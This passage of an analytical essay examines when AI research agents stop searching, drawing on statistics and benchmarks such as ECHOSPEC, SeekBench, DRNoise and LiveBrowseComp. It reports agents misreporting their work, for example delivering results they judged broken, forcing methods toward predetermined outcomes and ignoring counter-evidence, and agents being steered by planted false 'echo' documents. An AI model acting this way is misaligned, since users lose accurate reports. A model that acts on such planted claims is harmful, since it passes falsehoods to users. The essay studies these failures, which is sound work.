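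Most of these tricks select data. Only one, extending an experiment after seeing its results, is optional stopping in the strict sense. Meta now audits completed sessions for this and for searches across metrics or time windows to find a significant result. The agent makes all of these practices worse by making them quick. An analyst used to need hours to try twenty time windows, which gave some protection against such searches.

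King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, has a similar worry about systems that run their own laboratory experiments. He wants them to record every change of plan and use statistical methods suited to such changes. He also argues that anyone assessing the evidence must consider the whole search, including unsuccessful analyses.

### Documents that repeat one another

Each new participant in a trial brings new information, but a new web page may only repeat what another page said. If a document points to the right answer 60% of the time, it multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Eight independent documents that agree multiply the odds by about 26. If the eight are copies of one document, they still multiply the odds by only 1.5, and an agent that counts them as independent will be much too confident.

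Copying also strengthens the effect of one-sided stopping. Suppose that in the ten-document search every second document is a copy of the one before it. An agent that reads all ten answers X in half of its runs and Y in the other half, with no ties because five originals can't split evenly. An agent that stops when X leads by two answers X in 68.8% of runs, up from 54.9% without copies, because one original supporting X and its copy are enough to end the search.

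*ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested how copied claims affect real agents. The agents, built on small and medium-sized open models, searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia, with up to four searches per question and three passages per search. Each of the 1,114 questions had a known passage containing the answer. The experimenters added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a bare claim, which they call echoes. The claim gave a false answer in one version and the true answer in the other, with otherwise identical wording. The original passage stayed available.

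With one false echo, the agents switched to the false answer on 29–48% of the questions they had answered correctly with the clean collection. With eight, they switched on 58–66%. The model with 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

The results give less support to the premise that agents stop only for the answer they favour. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection. Eight echoes cut this to about 1.9, whether the repeated claim was true or false. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent stops once a passage states an answer. This is close to the rule that stops for either side, which wouldn't bias the result if the passages were balanced. Here they were far from balanced, so the verdicts followed the side with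 more passages.

The experiment didn't record which answer each agent expected, so it doesn't directly test direction-dependent stopping. An agent might treat true and false echoes alike and still stop sooner for its own favoured answer. But the experiment does show how easily someone could misread a log. In each of these runs, the search might end just after a page that agrees with the final answer, which would look like favouritism even if the agent would have stopped just as soon for the opposite claim.

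The echoes work so well because they fill the top of the search results, and the agent stops before it gets past them. Among questions that three of the agents had answered correctly on the clean collection, the share of runs that found the original passage fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. Agents that found it gave the false answer in 25–34% of runs with eight echoes, no more than with one, compared with 70–85% for agents that didn't find it. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That is plausible, but the runs that found the passage may also have involved easier questions or better queries, which would exaggerate the difference.

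More searching alone is a weak remedy. When the experimenters forced Search-R1 to search for three rounds, it averaged 3.18 searches and still switched to the false answer on 55.5% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 69.1% when it could stop freely. Removing near-duplicate passages from the results of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model didn't help. The experimenters' solution was to train that model, first on examples of searches that got past the echoes and then with rewards for finding the original passage and penalties for wrong answers. With eight false echoes, this cut the rate of switching from 59% to 29% and raised the share of all runs that found the passage from 7% to 26%. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, which is still poor.

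Agents can repeat one another too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) gave several agents a shared feed of information, and they accepted a rumour more than half the time. This remained true when they took a majority vote, and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. The papers share whatever errors the agent's training and methods produce, so a reader who treats them as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

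### Queries the agent chooses

The biggest difference between the two cases is probably that a research agent has considerable influence over whether the next document will be favourable, because it writes the query. A researcher testing a supplement usually can't decide whether the next participant will sleep well.

Suppose an agent always reads exactly 10 documents but words its queries so that 60% of the results support X instead of 50%. It will answer X in 63.3% of runs and Y in 16.6%. This modest slant biases the verdict more than one-sided stopping did with neutral queries. If 70% of the results support X, the agent answers X in 85.0% of runs. Someone who saw only these verdicts might blame the stopping rule, but fixing the amount of reading would change nothing because it is already fixed.

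An agent may also choose its queries based on what it has found, which can bias the averages in the opposite direction. Suppose it can search clinical trials or magazine articles, and keeps returning to whichever has looked more favourable to X. If the first trials it reads are unfavourable by chance, it stops reading trials and their average stays too low. If they are favourable by chance, it reads more trials and the average falls back towards its true value. Because only the low averages go uncorrected, the average for each source tends to understate its true support for X.

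Shin and colleagues call this optimistic sampling and prove that it biases each average downwards. Optimistic stopping, where a more favourable result ends the search sooner, biases it upwards. So does deciding afterwards to report whichever line looks best. When all three happen together, the net bias can have either sign. (The agent's reading as a whole may still lean towards X, because it reads more from whichever line really is more favourable.)

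The statistical result about optional stopping therefore predicts a bias only when the agent's choices other than when to stop are held constant. Xiao and colleagues write that the documents an agent opens are a selective sample, and that measuring what a search decision contributed requires an experiment that changes that decision.

### What a reader needs to know

Followers of the likelihood principle deny that a verdict needs correcting for how the search stopped. If a document supports the true answer with probability 0.6, each document in X's favour multiplies the odds on X by 1.5 and each one against divides them by 1.5. If X and Y started level, a lead of two documents gives X odds of $1.5^2$, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. The odds are the same whether the agent was waiting for X to lead, was waiting for either answer to lead, or ran out of time.

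As in Rouder's simulation, the stopping rule affects which records turn up but not their likelihood ratios. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes the same point, and the ten-document search confirms it. The one-sided agent answers X in 75.6% of runs when X is true and 33.6% when Y is true, a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea to work by the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage heard it from Barnard in 1952. In a remark reprinted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), Savage recalled thinking it a scandal that anyone in the profession could propose something so wrong, though he later found it hard to believe that anyone could resist something so right.

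The one-sided agent can still do harm even if we accept the principle. When Y is true, it wrongly answers X in 33.6% of runs, about twice the 16.6% for an agent that reads all ten documents. When X is true, it wrongly answers Y in only 13.9%. With no cap on reading, the false answers for X would reach 44.4%, the maximum under the 1/k bound for odds of 2.25. A Bayesian reader isn't misled as long as they know that the lead was only two, because a reader with 69% confidence already expects to be wrong 31% of the time.

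A user who sees the answer without the tally is in a different position. The word "X" means something different depending on who gives it:

| Verdict | Odds that it is right, from an even start |
|---|---|
| X, from an agent that reads exactly 10 | 3.8 to 1 |
| X, from an agent that stops when X leads by 2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Y, from an agent that stops when X leads by 2 | 4.0 to 1 |

A user who assumes that the agent read a fixed amount will be 79% confident in X when only 69% is justified. The same user will slightly undervalue a verdict for Y, which is stronger evidence when it comes from an agent that favoured X. So the Bayesian objection succeeds only for a reader who has the complete search record, not for one who has a verdict and a few supporting citations. Most users of research agents are closer to the second position. They may have a long list of sources that support the answer, but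 it doesn't show how many the agent found against it.

Even with a complete list of documents, a reader needs to know how much weight to give each one, and that depends partly on the query. Suppose an agent searches for "supplement sleep benefits", and each page it finds has a 0.9 probability of being favourable if the supplement works and 0.8 if it doesn't. Each favourable page then multiplies the odds that the supplement works by only 1.125, while each unfavourable page halves them, so it takes about six favourable pages to balance one unfavourable page. A reader or agent that gave every page the same weight would badly misjudge the evidence.

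The record may also leave out the reason for stopping, as it did for the researcher who stopped at an unfavourable result without recording it. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative when it affects the conclusions a Bayesian should draw, and an agent could easily have such a rule. A language model that retains some information about a large negative trial from its training might stop searching while the results still look good, and the list of opened documents would not show why.

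### When stopping sooner for one answer is rational

Another weakness of the premise about direction is that a well-founded expectation can justify stopping sooner for X. How much sooner depends on how sure the agent has to be before it answers.

How sure an agent should be before it answers depends on the cost of being wrong. Yang and colleagues use a simple version of this in training. A correct answer supported by the original source earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the agent has found that source and its answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average, which is better than declining when

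$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The agent should answer when the odds that it is right are better than $\lambda$ to 1, so a penalty of 19 requires 95% confidence. The penalty in their main training runs was only 0.1, so an agent that had found the source did best to answer whenever its confidence was above 9%. Under ordinary training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, the threshold is zero, and any guess scores better than admitting ignorance. The formula doesn't include the resources another search would use or the value of what it might find, but it sets the same standard for both answers.

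Suppose an agent has well-founded prior odds of 4 to 1 for X and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. Each independent document doubles or halves the odds. The agent stops in favour of X once it has found three more documents for X than for Y, which takes the odds to $4 \times 2^3$, or 32 to 1. A lead of two would take them only to 16 to 1. To stop in favour of Y, the agent needs seven more documents for Y than for X, because the evidence must first cancel the prior odds of 4 to 1. A lead of seven gives odds of $2^7/4$, or 32 to 1, for Y, while a lead of six gives only 16 to 1.

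X therefore needs a lead of three documents and Y a lead of seven, but the agent is equally reliable whichever answer it gives. The odds are 32 to 1 that it is right, so about one answer in 33 is wrong. The agent also reads less because of its expectation. If X is true in 80% of such cases, it reads about 10.5 documents on average. An agent that started from even odds would need a lead of five either way and would read about 14.

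The agent wrongly answers X in 12.4% of the cases where Y is true, but wrongly answers Y in only 0.7% of the cases where X is true. A Bayesian accepts this imbalance because Y is true less often. That is less reassuring to someone whose question is one of the Y cases, and a frequentist would want to know about the 12.4% error rate before relying on the agent.

The agent's reliability depends on its prior being right. Suppose X and Y are equally likely, but the agent still stops at a lead of three for X and seven for Y because its user would like X to be true. Its answers for X have odds of 8 to 1, well below the threshold, and one in nine is wrong. Its answers for Y have odds of 128 to 1. This agent and the original would produce identical logs from the same documents, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the 4 to 1 prior came from evidence.

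Language models may not use their expectations in this way at all. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their initial answer after seeing an outside suggestion. A Bayesian would give it a weight of 1, meaning that the earlier log-odds carry over in full. On arithmetic problems, all nine models measured gave it a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 4 to 1 shrink to 1.7 to 1. If research agents did the same, they would underuse a well-founded expectation, and it would shorten their searches less than it should. But a search through conflicting trials is very different from an arithmetic problem with one suggested answer, so research agents may behave differently.

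### What a user's belief is worth

A user's stated belief, unlike a hope, can count as evidence, and its weight depends on how often the user is right about such things. Kawada and Kellis derive the rational weight for any source that proposes an answer. With only two possible answers, a source that is right with probability $r$ multiplies the odds on its answer by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If a user is right 60% of the time, their view shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, which is less than one document does in the rational-stopping example. If they are right 80% of the time, the factor is 4, as much as two documents, and that alone would justify the leads of three and seven. If they are right half the time, the factor is 1, so their view doesn't change the odds, however firmly they state it.

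With more than two possible answers, agreement on one of them is stronger evidence, because a wrong guess is unlikely to land on that same answer. Suppose there are ten suppliers, and the user is right 60% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. The user's choice then multiplies the odds on that supplier by 13.5 against any particular rival. If all ten suppliers were equally likely beforehand, the chosen one still has only a 60% chance of being right, because the nine rivals share the other 40%.

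The user's belief may also rest on a source the agent will find itself, such as a magazine article, and the agent should then count that source only once. The agent can ask why the user holds the belief, and the answer may be more useful than the belief itself.

The formula suggests a way to tell whether an agent is treating an opinion as evidence or deferring to the user. A sleep physician's opinion should shorten the search more than a stranger's, and hoping for a particular answer should not shorten it at all. An agent that stops equally soon in all three cases is responding to what the user wants to hear.

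## How often agents answer before the evidence is sufficient

Premature stopping is easier to measure than direction-dependent stopping, because an evaluator can judge whether the evidence was sufficient when the agent answered without knowing which answer the agent favoured. Studies from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that agents often answer too early, but they provide very little evidence on whether agents do so more readily for one answer than for another.

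### Answers without good evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that grades each set of search results an agent receives. The results earn one point if they are clear, meaning straightforward and about a single subject, and one point if they are sufficient, meaning they seem to contain the answer to the query. The total, called the evidence state, is 0 (poor), 1 (partial) or 2 (good). A search for a film's director that returns pages about two films with the same title might score 1, because the answer is there but it isn't clear which film is the right one.

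Three experts developed the scheme by labelling 190 search records by hand. GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 records from six agents, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The questions came from seven public datasets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA questions need one fact each, while HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle questions require combining several.

Shao and colleagues counted a run as overconfident if the agent answered without ever reaching state 2. They also counted the opposite failure, in which the agent reached state 2 but never answered.

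| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with worked examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The last four agents learned to search by reinforcement learning. Together they answered too early in 35.3% of runs, a little over half the base model's rate. Search-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also failed to answer in nearly a fifth of its runs despite having good evidence.

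An appendix to the same paper gives a much higher figure, 76.5%, for early answers by the agents trained with reinforcement learning, and *DoGBench* repeats it. That figure must use a different measure from the table, where none of those agents exceeds 46.1%. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, so 35.3% is the safer figure.

Early answers were also less accurate. The agents trained by reinforcement learning were right 8.4% of the time when they answered in state 0 and 31.6% of the time in state 2. Even 31.6% is low, so either these models made poor use of good evidence or the grading was too generous.

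Another weakness of the grading is that GPT-4.1-mini compared each set of results with the query that produced it, not with the user's question. On a question with several steps, an agent could reach state 2 by finding the answer to the first step alone, and its early answer would not count as overconfident. But an agent that combined several partial results into a complete answer would count as overconfident even though it had enough evidence. It is hard to tell which error is more common.

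These figures probably describe past agents better than current ones, because the models were small even by 2025 standards. They also don't show whether agents stop early for answers they favour, because the evidence state records only whether an answer seems to be present, not which answer it is or whether the agent expected it. Shao and colleagues also removed the questions that agents could answer correctly without searching, which were the clearest cases where an agent had good reason to expect a particular answer.

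### What makes an agent stop

If agents stopped because they had enough evidence, those that had already found good evidence would answer sooner than those that hadn't. Shao and colleagues found almost no such difference for the base model, with or without worked examples, and only a small one for the agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some agents also kept searching after they had found the answer. In one run, ReSearch found a page stating that Jack Dee had won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, then kept searching for the winner.

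Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CaRT* that a model trained on successful searches, labelled with the point at which each one ended, might learn to stop for the wrong reasons. It might stop when the conversation is long or the last reply sounds confident, because these features often accompany sufficient evidence. *DoGBench* cites the paper as showing that models may rely on superficial cues such as the number of turns. Liu and colleagues raise this as a danger that their training method should prevent, not as a measured rate.

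Liu and colleagues train models on pairs of nearly identical records. In one set of experiments, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and the model decides when the doctor has learned enough for a diagnosis. The researchers look for an exchange that raises the rate of correct diagnoses by 50% or more, and label the record "stop" at that point. They then replace only that exchange with a less useful one, so that the rate falls below 30%, and label the new record "continue". Both records have the same number of turns, so the model can't tell them apart by counting turns. Models trained on these pairs gathered information more efficiently and made more correct diagnoses than models fine-tuned in other ways.

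The pairs differ in how much the doctor knows, not in which diagnosis the evidence favours. Testing whether the direction of the evidence affects stopping would require pairs in which the last exchange supports the expected diagnosis in one record and counts equally strongly against it in the other.

### Newer agents

*DoGBench* tested much more capable agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent received a software project and either a change to its code or a report of a gap in its documentation. The agent had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write one. The experimenters examined 1,267 submissions and traced each serious defect to the agent's actions.

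In 33.1% of submissions, the agent found related material but stopped before it reached the decisive evidence, such as the code that controlled the feature, and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it stopped at the first page that seemed reasonable to edit and missed others that the same change affected. In 27.3%, it settled too early on a narrow reading of the task. A submission could have several of these faults, so the percentages can't be added.

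The experimenters found no clear relationship between stopping an investigation early and the length of a run, because an agent could stop looking for evidence and then spend a long time drafting and revising. Task difficulty and effort were also almost uncorrelated (about 0.03), whether the experimenters measured effort in text processed, actions taken or tools used. A long log is therefore weak evidence that an agent investigated thoroughly.

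*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks, most based on recently published scientific papers. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments and write a report. An AI judge then checked each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

One of these is called "premature termination", but it refers to giving up when code or equipment causes trouble rather than answering on thin evidence. Together with two other failures to change a plan, it makes up only about 3% of recorded failures. "Shallow search" is much closer to premature stopping as defined here, and the judge found it in 54.9% of runs. In one such run, the agent had to estimate greenhouse gas emissions from argan oil production. When a search didn't find the energy used in extraction, the agent substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut oil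 without consulting the standard databases for such estimates.

Neither set of figures is directly comparable with SeekBench's. *DoGBench* started from defects and looked for their causes, so its figures might leave out agents that stopped just as early but guessed correctly. Fei and colleagues gave every run a fixed limit on time and text, and they couldn't rule out that agents searched less because they were running short of either. They also consider their judge less reliable on the group of failures that includes shallow search. Still, both studies suggest that premature stopping remains common in much stronger models.

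It is harder to tell whether agents stop early in favour of a particular answer. *DoGBench* reports that agents expecting to make an edit looked for somewhere to put the text, and didn't reconsider even when they later found evidence that no edit was needed. It also reports that other agents concluded too quickly that no edit was needed. They searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and assumed that someone had left it out deliberately. The first mistake looks like a bias towards the expected answer, but both fit an agent that commits to its first impression, whatever that is.

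### A single document that gives the answer

*DRNoise* is the most informative of these benchmarks about premature stopping, because it changes one thing and measures the effect. In each of its 100 tasks, no single truthful document states the answer. The agent has to work it out from records such as delivery logs and safety certificates, and either of two separate sets of records is enough. In the clean condition, the agent searches for these records among a large collection of unrelated documents. The misleading condition keeps all the records and adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a false answer.

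| Model | Correct, clean condition | Correct, misleading condition | Switched to the false answer, among tasks solved in the clean condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The false document made GPT-5.4's searches less complete as well as shorter. The agent retrieved a complete set of records in 45 of the 100 clean runs but only 16 of the misleading ones. It still found at least one truthful record in every misleading run.

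A refutation of the false answer exists in every misleading task, but that is no help to an agent that stops before finding it. *DRNoise* therefore separates the refutations that exist from those an agent obtains before it answers. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent obtains one. Let $\delta_0$ be the probability that it gives the false answer without a refutation, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it does so despite having one. The overall probability of the false answer is

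$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1.$$

Premature stopping lowers $r$, while ignoring evidence already found raises $\delta_1$. Better stopping would reduce only the errors that come from the first problem.

The experimenters also derive a minimum value for $r$. Suppose that an agent needs to make $m$ steps of progress to obtain a refutation. Before each search it stops with probability at most $s$, and each search it does make has at least a probability $p$ of achieving a step. Each step is then a race between making progress and stopping. With no limit on searches,

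$$r \ge \left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}.$$

Suppose an agent needs three steps to reach a refutation, has a 10% chance of stopping before each search, and makes progress in half of its searches. It completes each step before stopping with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, and all three with probability 55%. Even if it never gives the false answer after seeing a refutation, it may still do so in up to 45% of runs. The rate could be lower because an agent that stops early might still reject the false answer. With a limit of ten searches, the probability of completing all three steps is already 53%, so removing the limit adds little. The experimenters didn't estimate the chance of stopping or of making progress for any real model.

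When GPT-5.4 was given every record for a task together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. In an ordinary misleading run, it had switched to the false answer on 68 tasks that it could solve in the clean condition. With all the records it got only nine tasks wrong, so it must have answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly. Stopping the search too early is a plausible explanation for many of these errors, but not the only one, because an agent that is given every record also doesn't have to find the right ones.

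The way a document presents its claim also affects how often agents switch answers. The switching rate fell from 84.0% to 54.3% when the false answer appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post instead of a trade review, but barely changed, to 82.7%, when it was attributed to an official audit. A general instruction to verify the answer and not to stop at the first plausible one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Instructions that warned about summaries and told the agent to check them against records raised it to 67% and 64%, but these revealed what kind of trap to expect.

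None of this shows that agents stop sooner for an answer they already favour. The tasks are invented, so a model shouldn't remember an answer to them, and no user expresses a preference. The false document may create an expectation once the agent has read it, but the experimenters didn't compare it with an equally direct document against the same answer. When they kept the false document but replaced one set of records with a document that directly stated the true answer, accuracy rose from 12% to 63%. This suggests that much of the false answer's appeal came from being stated directly. The result agrees with the echo experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which repeated claims shortened searches about equally whether they were true or false.

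### Evidence that agents find and ignore

More searching wouldn't fix every wrong answer. *DRNoise* examines three of GPT-5.4's failures. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, when the records still allowed both the true answer and the false one. In another, it had to name a branch with a working battery, but it had already retrieved a record showing that the battery at the branch it chose was under maintenance.

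In the remaining case, the agent was asked which supplier had delivered all its April shipments on time. It retrieved a record showing that Rook Machining's delivery, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06, and retrieved the same record again two searches later. It also had enough evidence to identify the right supplier, but it still answered Rook Machining. It made nine searches, compared with five in the clean condition, where it answered correctly. The experimenters chose these cases to illustrate different failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

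Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour on a larger scale. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model had predicted the energy demand of heating and cooling systems 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and the result therefore "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with that result.

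Some of these failures appear to favour a particular conclusion. The judge found that agents had forced their methods to fit a predetermined outcome in 39.2% of runs, and had acknowledged counter-evidence but ignored it in their conclusions in 60.8%. But these figures concern how agents interpret and report evidence, not when they stop looking for it. The list of 45 failures also has no category for ignoring evidence that supports a conclusion, so the figures can't show whether agents ignore opposing evidence more often than supporting evidence.

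### Why early answers need not favour one side

A high rate of early answers doesn't imply a directional bias, because the rate is an average. Suppose that the first evidence an agent finds supports its favoured answer in half of all runs and opposes it in the other half. If the agent answers too early with probability $a$ after support and $b$ after opposition, its overall rate is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

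The base model's early-stopping rate in SeekBench was 63.1%, but this overall rate doesn't show whether the model stopped early more often after evidence that supported its favoured answer than after evidence that opposed it. If the two kinds of evidence were equally common, an agent that stopped early 63.1% of the time after either kind would have the same overall rate as one that always stopped early after support and did so 26.2% of the time after opposition.

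For the same reason, a fall in the overall rate may conceal a new bias. Training could reduce an agent's rate of early stopping from 63.1% to 35.3% by making it stop early less often, whether the evidence supports or opposes its favoured answer. The overall rate could also fall to 35.3% if the agent stopped early 60% of the time after supporting evidence and about 11% of the time after opposing evidence. Developers would see the same improvement in both cases, although in the second the agent would be more than five times as likely to stop early after support as after opposition.

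Lopsided answers don't show whether an agent stops sooner when the evidence favours its preferred answer either. In *DoGBench*, GPT-5.5 clearly leaned towards editing documentation. It made an edit in 25 of the 35 cases that needed none, but missed only 3 of the 82 that needed one. It might have stopped investigating sooner when the evidence favoured an edit, but it might equally have investigated every case equally thoroughly and required less evidence to edit than to leave the documentation alone.

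## Whether an expected or preferred answer shortens or skews the search

In direct tests by psychologists, people gathered less evidence when they liked what it showed, although the effect was modest in the experiment that best ruled out other explanations. In experiments on agents, a suggested answer badly skewed what some models searched for and read, but the researchers didn't report whether it also made the models stop sooner.

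### How people stop for good news

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. They told some volunteers that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so only the meaning of the result differed. Volunteers for whom no change was bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* presents the work as a study of when people stop looking for information.

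Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. According to an account that Decision Science News quotes, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

The medical experiment doesn't fully separate what people wanted from what they expected. Most people assume they don't have a dangerous deficiency, so a bad result is surprising as well as unwelcome. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and the strip is right 90% of the time. The chance of having the deficiency is then about 0.6% after a good result and still only about 32% after a bad one. Even someone with no preference would accept the good result and repeat the bad one. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot,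 2019) makes the same point about patients who seek a second opinion after bad news.

Their own experiment removes this problem. Players watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and had to decide which kind of factory they were in. Each object had a 60% chance of being a telephone in a telephone factory and a 40% chance in a television factory. The two kinds of factory were equally likely. Players could answer at any moment, and the belt kept running until they did.

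The experimenters gave each player an investment in one kind of factory. Players won points when they were in that kind and lost points when they were in the other, whatever they answered. They also won points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one. Players therefore had a reason to hope for their own kind of factory but no reason to say they were in it when they weren't. They couldn't choose what came along the belt next, so the experiment measures when people stop separately from what they choose to look at.

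After exclusions, the analysis covered 84 people, who each played 80 rounds. They said they were in the factory they hoped for in 53.7% of rounds, more often than they were. When they gave that answer, they stopped sooner and needed a smaller majority of supporting objects. They mistook 31.0% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones, and 24.8% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern.

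The bias would be hard to notice from a single player's verdict. Given those error rates and equal numbers of each factory, a player who gave the welcome answer would be right about 71% of the time, and one who gave the unwelcome answer about 74%. Gesiarz and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between the two answers. The gap was wider in the ten-document search described earlier, where a verdict for the favoured answer was right 69% of the time and a verdict against it 80%.

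The researchers also tried to explain why players stopped sooner for good news. They used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries. The player answers when the total reaches one of them. Stopping sooner for the welcome answer could mean that the total starts nearer to the boundary for that answer, or moves towards it faster.

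Gesiarz and colleagues found that, on average, players started closer to the welcome answer and accumulated evidence faster in the factory they hoped for. The average starting point was 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the boundaries, where 0.5 is neutral. If the evidence were useless, this tiny head start would produce the welcome answer 51.2% of the time. Faster accumulation was more widespread, affecting an estimated 87% of players, while 62% had a starting point on the welcome side.

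More evidence gradually overcomes a head start, but someone who gives favourable evidence too much weight can keep moving towards the answer they prefer however much they see. If research agents had this second bias, making them read more wouldn't reliably correct it.

A research agent has no financial stake in the answer, so its preference for one must come from its training, its user or something it finds early in the search.

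### Answers the agent already suspects

The best evidence on answers that agents remember comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They started with BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that give obscure clues to a short answer. BrowseComp is meant to test whether agents can find information on the web, so the researchers measured how well the models did without web access.

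Each model had four attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions from memory, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest scorer, solved 20.4%. This scoring overstates what the models know, because a lucky guess counts as much as firm knowledge. MiniMax's average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. Still, an agent that gives the right answer even once in four attempts probably has some idea where to look.

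The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without the web, every model they tested solved fewer than 2%. Human searchers found the new questions about as hard as the old ones, solving 31% and 30% of them, but the agents did much worse on the new ones even with search tools. GPT-5.4's score, for example, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. The abstract reports a fall of 25–40 points, but the individual scores show falls of about 14–36 points across the 11 models.

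Most searches also took more steps on the new benchmark. On BrowseComp, the agents finished a cluster of questions after very few turns, but this cluster largely disappeared on the new benchmark. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes the charts, which cover Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers infer that, on BrowseComp, agents often suspected the answer at the start and used one or two searches to confirm it.

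That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the short searches biased. One BrowseComp question asks for a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. An agent that suspects a particular school can check the clues in a couple of searches. An agent with no idea has to find some candidates before making the same checks. Both might require the same evidence before answering.

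An agent with good reason to expect an answer should also need less new evidence for it, as the earlier example of the 4 to 1 prior showed. We can tell justified confidence from bias by checking how often short searches end in wrong answers. Suppose two agents each finish 100 questions within two searches, but one gets 95 right and the other gets 60. Their step counts look the same, but only the first agent's confidence is justified. *LiveBrowseComp* reports how long the searches were, which isn't enough to tell these agents apart.

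New questions also can't show how agents search when they expect a false answer, because the agents have no expected answer to confirm. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 800 questions in English and Chinese built from recent facts, has the same limitation. A more informative test would compare questions on which the model remembers an outdated or mistaken answer with questions on which it remembers the right one.

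### Searching without the supporting documents

In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* prevented agents from confirming what they knew. It used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the correct answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant pages and pages that looked useful but weren't.

All six models did worse than they had without search tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, again with four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5, which had solved 44.5% of the questions from memory, now solved 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The researchers conclude that agents use search largely to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation.

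Part of the drop may come from the instructions. The prompt for models without tools included instructions to commit to an answer and make a best guess if uncertain. The default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources, avoid unsupported speculation, and answer once the agent had enough information. A model that followed both prompts would give its guess without tools but might withhold it when searching, and a refusal to answer is scored as a failure, just as a wrong answer is.

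It can also be reasonable to lose confidence after an unsuccessful search. Suppose an agent is 40% sure of an answer. Its search would find support 80% of the time if the answer were right, and something that looked like support 10% of the time if it were wrong. If the search finds no support, the agent's confidence should fall to about 13%. That is a good reason to look for alternatives, but not to switch to an even less likely answer, as the agents may have done when they could find only misleading pages.

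Many of these agents abandoned a correct answer when they couldn't find support for it, so they didn't simply settle on what they remembered. An agent that stuck to its first answer would have lost fewer points here. The result fits better with an agent that looks for a document to cite and may accept a poor one.

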